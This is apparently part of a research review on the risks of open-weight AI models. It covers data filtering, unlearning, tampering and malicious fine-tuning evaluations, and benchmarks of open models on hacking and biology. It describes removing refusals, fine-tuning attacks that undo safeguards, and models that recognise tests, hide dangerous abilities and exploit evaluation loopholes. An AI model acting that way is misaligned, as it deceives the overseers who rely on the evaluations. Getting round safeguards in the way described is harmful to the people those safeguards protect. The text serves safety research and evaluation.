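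OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the scores. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

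The most likely reason is that OpenAI removed much less. Suppose a training set explains a laboratory technique in 10,000 documents (an invented number). Removing half of them still leaves 5,000, and a large model may need only a few. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on their subject, even though this meant losing much harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues also isolated the effect of the filter better, because they compared models with the same design and the same amount of training. The two OpenAI models were separate products, so o4-mini could have been weaker at biology for an unrelated reason, which would hide the filter's effect. Model size may also matter, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, a filter that works at 6.9 billion parameters could fail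 in the 116.8-billion-parameter gpt-oss.

Outsiders can't settle this because companies rarely publish how much they filtered or how. On present evidence, the gpt-oss result is more a warning about partial filtering than proof that filtering fails. Wallace and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring, since an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology text. But that would mean the model had already learned most of what the text would teach.

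### Supplying what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt, and the filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker could similarly supply text from a textbook or connect the model to a search engine.

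Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous material wherever the material comes from. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also worked better than either method alone against attackers who put worked examples in the prompt. But every defence the researchers tested, including this combination, failed when they fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract. Anyone who has the weights can do both.

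In 2025 the team played down this weakness, arguing that someone who can find hazardous information with a search tool gains little from a model that repeats it. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead authors, has since changed his mind and writes that he was thinking too much about the chatbots of the time (O'Brien, 2026). He knows how to code but gets "tremendous uplift" from the AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A capable agent could likewise help someone who already has the right papers but can't plan the work or fix what goes wrong.

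He now worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and that his own paper made it look too promising. He thinks a safe open-weight model would have to be unable to learn the dangerous subject and also unable to reason about it when given the facts. He doesn't think scaling up known techniques will achieve this, and he expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time. I find no reason in the experiments to disagree with him.

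Some readers of his post also objected that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology, which no developer would want to remove. The 6.9-billion-parameter models are too weak to test this. Casper and colleagues also list it as an open question, since language models can sometimes infer general facts from scattered hints in their training data.

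For a closed model, the ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. In principle, a developer could achieve something similar within the weights by training the model so that hazardous text changes only one designated block of parameters. It could then keep the full model for vetted customers and publish a copy without the block. The published copy would be safer only if the hazardous knowledge had stayed inside the block, and, like a filtered model, it could still use the missing text if an attacker supplied it.

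### Knowledge and attitudes

Filtering works less well on a model's behaviour than on its knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and then given the models ordinary safety training. Some of these models were easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked several versions of one such model, filtering did not consistently make it more resistant to fine-tuning.

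They suggest that the difference depends on how much information the behaviour requires. To help with a pathogen, a model needs precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It can learn to be abusive, or to agree to harmful requests, from almost any text, because these behaviours require no special facts. A model may even need some exposure to abuse to recognise and avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

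Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering is effective when developers remove a whole scientific or engineering domain, but not when they remove only a niche topic. Developers therefore have to give up harmless knowledge from the surrounding field too, because removing only the few most dangerous pages doesn't work.

### Removing the skill to attack computers

In autumn 2026, several Chinese companies applied filtering to hacking knowledge, in some cases on models hundreds of times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. They did this while Beijing was proposing to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

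Moonshot published the most informative figures. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company found that cyber material had entered the later stages of training. It removed the material from the mid-training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor and that nobody had independently verified the results.

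The filtered model kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered version's score. General coding skill probably accounts for much of that, since understanding how a program works helps a model work out how to break it. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company could meet that aim and still publish the best hacking model that anyone can download, as long as some closed model was better. The comparison covers only the models as Moonshot trained them, so it doesn't measure how much ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

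Before releasing Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent filtered material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the model's training data but kept material on finding and repairing flaws, Sunil and Baptista reported in Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. They also reported that Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that the model posed a higher risk of helping people break into software, and that the company planned to publish the weights later with a report on its safety tests.

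Tencent removed some material that defenders would miss, since they use penetration testing to check their own systems and reverse engineering to study malicious software. It also kept some that attackers can use, because finding a flaw is the first step towards either exploiting or fixing it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely intertwined.

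Alibaba similarly removed offensive data and kept defensive data for Qwen4-Max in November. Its internal experts judged that the model had become better at defence and safer against offensive use, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). But Alibaba did not publish the weights, so it still controls access to the model and does not have to rely on the filter alone.

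An open-weight model has no such second barrier, and a shortage of training data would slow an attacker much less in hacking than in biology. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be better at cyberattacks, they could use challenges from public hacking competitions. These are practice exercises rather than attacks on real companies, but they have the clear test of success that reinforcement learning needs.

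## How can a company test what a modified copy could do?

Before publishing a model's weights, a company can run a worst-case evaluation, in which its staff remove the refusals from a copy, train it to be as dangerous as they can make it, and measure what it can do. This reveals far more about an open release than testing the unmodified model, but the result depends on how skilled the staff are at attacking the model, and it can go out of date within months.

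### What an ordinary test misses

Testers usually look for dangerous behaviour by trying prompts. If a prompt gets hazardous instructions out of a model, they know the model can give them, but they learn much less if every prompt fails. Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. The model's worst behaviour is therefore at least as bad as the worst the testers found, and may be much worse.

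Publishing the weights makes the bound less useful, because attackers can change the model as well as the prompt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model can pass its safety evaluation and still be turned into modified versions that would have failed, and that nobody has a way to check these versions before people use them. The company cannot test every future version, but it can try to estimate the most harmful one that a capable person could make and ask whether it would publish that one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open model.

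Che and colleagues measured how much suppressed knowledge goes undetected when testers change only the prompt. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model for each method. Adding one published TAR model brought the total to 65. They attacked these models in eleven ways. Five changed only the prompt, and six altered the weights or internal representations. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, for the original model and the best version from each of four methods.

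| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The circuit-breaking model still had nearly all its knowledge of the subject, but a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that it knew almost nothing. TAR held up best, but its model wrote so badly that it scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversation, against 0.78 for the original. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning undid leading unlearning methods.

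### Do tampering tests predict other failures?

A developer also wants to know how well a model will resist future attacks. Che and colleagues couldn't test those, so they used the five prompt attacks as stand-ins and checked whether tampering results predicted how well those attacks worked. Models that revealed more knowledge under tampering tended to reveal more under prompting too, and fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack. A developer can therefore treat the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract. The estimate is also useful for closed models, and the tampering attacks took less computation than the best prompt attacks.

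Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, so testing a model against a few well-chosen attacks reveals much about how it would do against the others.

These findings are encouraging, but all the unlearning experiments used one small model, and the "unforeseen" attacks were methods that researchers already knew. A new kind of attack might not follow the pattern. The experiments also measured only how much suppressed knowledge an attacker could recover. Tampering raised the original model's score only from 70% to 71%. An attacker with more money and better data might teach a model new abilities, and a company needs a different experiment to test how far that could go.

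### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before releasing the larger gpt-oss model, OpenAI tested what a modified copy could do, using a method that Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. To simulate this attacker, they applied OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods to a near-final version of the model.

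OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, while its score on a general science test held steady. The researchers then trained copies specifically for biology and for hacking. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the danger level and that a little more training would not change that.

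**Biology.** OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. To get gpt-oss as close to that level as possible, Wallace and colleagues trained it to search the web while it reasoned and gave it a mix of public and internal biology exercises. They focused especially on its ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, because it lagged furthest behind human experts there.

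They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 trained not to refuse. o3 is a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. They also compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did as follows on OpenAI's four main tests:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
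| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

The long-answer test shows why the training was necessary. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The copy fell short of the 54% expert baseline on finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

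SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The most dangerous versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. These external tests were therefore slightly less reassuring than OpenAI's own, in which o3 was ahead on three of four. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's comparison.

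For hacking, the concern was skilled attackers who use AI to automate their operations. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions. They then tested the model on unseen professional-level challenges and on five simulated computer networks.

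The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained it heavily on this kind of work, so a little more hacking practice did not fix these failures.

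An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

share of challenges solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how independent the attempts are. Suppose p is 10% and the attacker makes ten attempts. If the attempts are fully independent, α is 1 and the chance of at least one success is 65%. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, the chance is 28%. The fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own computer. Someone trying to break into a live system would probably be noticed after so many failures.

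### How much the gpt-oss result proves

Wallace and colleagues concluded that even the worst-case version of gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3 and added little to the biological abilities of existing open models. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Their evidence that it added little is fairly strong, because the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's advantage. They did not fine-tune the other open models or, in most cases, give them the same tools.

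The case that gpt-oss was safe in absolute terms is weaker. Most of the tests substituted harmless questions for dangerous work, and none measured whether a novice with the model could achieve more than one without it. The researchers acknowledge that they had limited training data, gave the model fairly simple tools, and did not retrain it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A better-equipped attacker might get further.

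The models used for comparison are also out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. Today's best open models are therefore well ahead of the ones OpenAI used in 2025. This makes the release of gpt-oss look less important, since an attacker now has better open models to start from. But a company that publishes one of those newer models can't rely on the finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 to show that its own model is safe.

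A company could instead compare its model with the latest rivals, but Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in this approach. Each release may be only slightly more capable than the last, yet a series of them could still push open models past the danger level. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk that a single release adds. They also expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

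The 2025 result can go out of date even for gpt-oss itself, because attackers get better software for running the same weights and better data for training them. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to write some of their training exercises, and an attacker can now use a stronger model. OpenAI's worst case is therefore also a lower bound on what a modified copy could do, though it is much more informative than a refusal rate.

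Outsiders may also find new uses for a model once they have it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a report of 29 October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A company that tests a model only on standard hacking challenges could easily miss a use like this, which depends on how other people publish and distribute their software.

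### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that language models can internally distinguish a test from real use and might hide dangerous abilities during testing. Tse and colleagues add that the most advanced models increasingly make this distinction and exploit loopholes in their evaluations.

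Malicious fine-tuning offers some protection against a model that deliberately fails tests, because failing earns no reward. But the training can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces at least occasionally. If the model never seriously attempts a task, there is no success to reward, and the testers could wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. Training on written examples of good answers could help, since the model doesn't have to find the answers itself, but somebody has to write the examples.

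### How much testing is enough?

Few developers of open models test them in a way that suits an open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers mostly rely on methods designed for closed models, which don't account for the particular risks of open weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches instead. Only one family met the criteria labeled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

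Larger releases since then have not clearly changed this. Mistral's published figures for Large 4 and Moonshot's for Kimi K3.1 Pro cover only the unmodified models. But researchers have started to apply worst-case methods beyond language models. Scale AI describes BioRiskEval, a test for open biological foundation models, which learn from biological data such as genetic sequences. The test checks whether fine-tuning can restore harmful abilities and whether dangerous knowledge remains in the model's internal layers.

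One reason to limit testing is cost, since few developers can spend as much as the attacker OpenAI imagined, and a small company that releases a weak model should not have to. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) uses "proportional" differently from Paskov and colleagues, to mean that the information a test provides should justify its burden. A tester would start with cheap methods and move to more demanding ones if the results were inconclusive, if the model scored too high for the test to measure, or if the risk looked greater than expected.

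Removing a model's refusals is cheap, so a company could do it for every open release and run its standard danger tests on the modified copy. If that copy did badly even with good tools, the company might reasonably stop testing there. If it came close to expert level, the company would have reason to pay for specialised training like OpenAI's before publishing the weights.

Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones. I think this sets the bar too high. According to Epoch AI's figures, open models usually trail the leading closed models, so these measures would rarely apply. But an open model that is several months behind can still be the most dangerous one that anyone can modify.

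### Who checks the company's work?

OpenAI chose the imagined attacker, the training data and most of the tests for gpt-oss, and then decided whether to release it. SecureBio provided an outside check on biology, and other groups, including the evaluation organisation METR, gave feedback. Wallace and colleagues report no equivalent external tests for hacking. They had good reason not to publish the weights of the dangerous copies, but this means outsiders cannot rerun the tests on those copies. Outsiders can repeat the attack using the public weights of gpt-oss, but only after it is too late to stop the release.

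Even a well-run external check might not settle what a modified copy could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that existing evaluation methods do not yet give developers enough confidence in the results to show restraint because of them. A company that has spent heavily on a model and sees rivals publishing theirs will find it hard to let an uncertain result hold it back.

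Governments can also do the testing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI has no stake in selling the models, but it works in a political setting. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to claim that "American AI dominates".

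For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model's weights and ran it on their own servers. They published the results on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. They judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose.

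CAISI calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound because they cover only prompting. It did not test a version with the model's safeguards removed. This omission probably matters little for software attacks, since the model was already willing to build them, though it is unclear how much extra training would improve its ability to do so. The omission is more serious for biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, but CAISI scored whether it complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The assessment therefore cannot show how useful a copy without safeguards would be to someone planning an attack.

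The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

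A year earlier, every model in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had scored zero on simulated networks when given no hints. The networks were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the newer result is a good reason not to extend OpenAI's reassuring findings on hacking to newer open models. The newer simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, since it had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 also failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

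Moonshot released the model in stages, so the two governments could warn people before the weights were out. But four days left little time to act on a warning, and UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They describe no tests of a modified version. Government testers would need far more computing power to carry out an attack like OpenAI's, as well as specialised data and people who know how to train large models. Even running the models takes outside help. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that NIST has looked for companies to host open-weight models for CAISI to test.

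## How much do open weights add to the risk that already exists?

The added risk varies greatly by type of harm. Open image models have plainly made it easier to create sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. At hacking, open models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, but there are few documented attacks that depended on them. In biology, the main trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable result for 2026 models has appeared.

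### Harm with the release minus harm without it

People who want to do harm already have search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and closed chatbots. To judge a release, one has to subtract what they could do with those. The difference is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A model's marginal risk is the expected harm its release adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers would complete 200 break-ins a year without a certain open model and 230 with it, at an average cost of $1 million each. The marginal risk is $30 million a year. The hackers might use the model in 150 of the 230 break-ins, but 120 of those would have succeeded with another tool. Counting all 150 would give five times the true figure. Marginal risk can also be negative,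 if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

"Without the release" can mean several things. If the company would otherwise have sold access through an API, and hackers would have abused it, bringing the total to 210 break-ins, publishing the weights adds only $20 million in harm. If a rival would have published an equally good model three months later, the release brings the harm forward by those three months and adds about $7.5 million. All of these comparisons are fair, but a company can make its release look safer by choosing the one with the smallest number.

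### Six steps for working it out

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step procedure for this kind of analysis, based on the way computer security specialists model threats. They tried it on two harms:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
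| 2. Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping came first; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful misuse of an open model | Real incidents with clear harm |
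| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and spot attacks | Authorities can act against specialised models and distribution, but not against all image models |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for images. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked, each on a different kind of misuse, had skipped or only partly completed the steps needed to assess this risk. Those six studies could still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had made anything worse.

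The framework explains why people in this debate often talk past each other. One researcher shows that an open model gives accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and another replies that the information is on the internet anyway. Both are correct, because the first describes what the model can do and the second describes the existing risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Open weights add less risk the more often such attacks succeed on closed models.

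The framework covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse, and it does not weigh harms against benefits. Its conclusion about hacking also depended heavily on the sixth step, in which Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions were reasonable in early 2024 but need checking again.

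### Sexual images

The evidence of added harm is strongest for images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight diffusion models, a type of image generator, have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. They cite, among other sources, a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down.

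The tool's popularity does not by itself prove a large marginal risk, since offenders could have switched to something else. But the alternatives were worse for them. Photoshop takes skill and time for each image. A company that runs a closed image generator can block requests, although Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that people have used popular chatbots to make abuse images despite their guardrails.

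Open image models such as Stable Diffusion removed several obstacles to making harmful images. Someone can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and a non-expert can then generate images of that person by typing a description. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues add that large numbers of synthetic child abuse images may overwhelm the police, who must work out which images show a real child in danger.

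The evidence is also better here because the image is itself the harmful product and it circulates, so investigators can collect it and study how someone made it. They may never see a model's answer to a question about explosives, because it can stay on the laptop that produced it.

Even so, the next open image model may add little risk, because offenders' existing tools will keep working whatever safeguards the new model has. Most of the marginal risk came from the early releases, and later decisions can't reverse it.

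### Documented misuse of text models

For text models, the public record is mostly anecdotes. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended a program that removes guardrails. Casper and colleagues mention that researchers have found copies of open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

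Hugging Face now lists more than 6,000 models modified with one popular method for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. That is good evidence that people want models that never refuse, but much weaker evidence of harm. Some users want pornography, and some resent a few companies deciding what a model may discuss. Security researchers also have uses for these models, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

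Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, worries less about the information altered models provide than about their tone. Some of them respond to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, and he fears how that could affect someone with no other social connection. A benchmark of chemistry knowledge would not measure this effect. Even a small, outdated model could cause this harm, so the competition between open and closed models has little effect on it.

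None of these cases shows an attack that would have failed without open weights. Estimates of how much open models could add to hacking have to rely mainly on tests.

### How close open models are at hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short security tasks, ranging from exercises for people with no security background to problems that usually take an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

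AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was behind the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Overall, it estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

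The estimate may be slightly too long, because a determined attacker would work harder than AISI did to get the best performance from the open models. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the results provide the least evidence about the most dangerous skills.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model in a similar range to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a set of long, multi-stage attacks, often finishing the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failing to complete the attack.

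That is reassuring about GLM-5.2 but less so about its successors, because a model that nearly always fails at a long attack may need only a modest improvement at each stage to usually succeed. Suppose an attack has ten stages and a single failure ends it (the numbers are invented). A model that gets through each stage 80% of the time completes the attack 11% of the time. At 90% per stage, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60%.

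Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and succeeded in one of ten attempts at the same network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and provides the initial access. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's reliability is still unclear, because one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

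Price also affects the risk. At advertised prices, one full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if failures are partly bad luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same point.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on tests of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology capabilities. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

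The model had refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests. SaferAI's tasks may not have stated a malicious purpose, and CAISI also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with building exploits. These gaps in the safeguards hardly matter for skilled attackers, who can remove refusals anyway. They matter more for people who don't know how to remove refusals, since SaferAI's result suggests that they often wouldn't need to.

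### What defenders can do with a few months

Estimates of how far open-weight models generally lag behind closed ones have also fallen. A 2024 Epoch AI report, summarised in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on outside data, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 averages four. The measured lag also depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in CAISI's overall evaluation but only five on AISI's short hacking tasks.

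AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. When a closed model gains a new hacking skill, defenders have some months to use it to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with the same skill and no working safeguards. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast people fix the flaws.

Suppose, in a hypothetical timetable, that a closed model exposes a new type of software flaw in January. Software makers take two months to write fixes, and their customers take four more to install them, so most customers are protected by July. If open models catch up after seven months, in August, the fixes have been installed just in time. If they catch up after four months, in May, attackers have two months to target customers who have not updated.

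This only works if defenders can use the closed model and do so. Security researchers told Michigan Public that companies which scan and patch their systems with the best closed models may still have an advantage over attackers with open ones. A hospital with old software and a small budget may gain nothing. An open model can also do damage without matching the best closed models. GLM 5.3, for example, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

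A constant lag gets more serious if closed models improve faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. At AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would catch up between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether they will repeat those jumps.

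Kimi K3 had not done so in July. In mid-August Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the 320-billion-parameter model during the delay, and that Z.ai then released it under a permissive licence. Two weeks is enough to fix the most urgent flaws, but most organisations take much longer to update everything they run.

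The same few months help even less against other harms. Software makers can release a fix in days, but vaccines and disease surveillance take years to build, and no comparable fix can protect a teenager from fake nudes.

### Biology

Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies, both from 2024, in which people with a language model were not significantly better than people with the internet at getting the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main barrier, because an attacker must also obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work.

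A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 tested this more directly. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. Few people in either group finished the series, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The trial is better evidence than any quiz score, because a novice can read a correct protocol and still contaminate the sample.

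However, the trial does not rule out a modest effect, because a trial of this size in which nearly everyone fails can detect only a large one. Suppose AI help doubled the share of novices who finish, from 6% to 12% (again, invented figures). With about 75 people in each group, roughly nine would succeed with AI and four or five without it, a difference that chance alone often produces.

It is also weaker evidence about the models available now. *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting lab work, which is where a novice without a supervisor is most likely to get stuck. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites a different uplift trial, in which people with a model were about four times more accurate than those without one. Accuracy on a set task is easier to achieve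 than working virus cultures, so the two trials do not necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that models help a good deal with knowledge and planning, but that in 2025 hands-on work still held people back.

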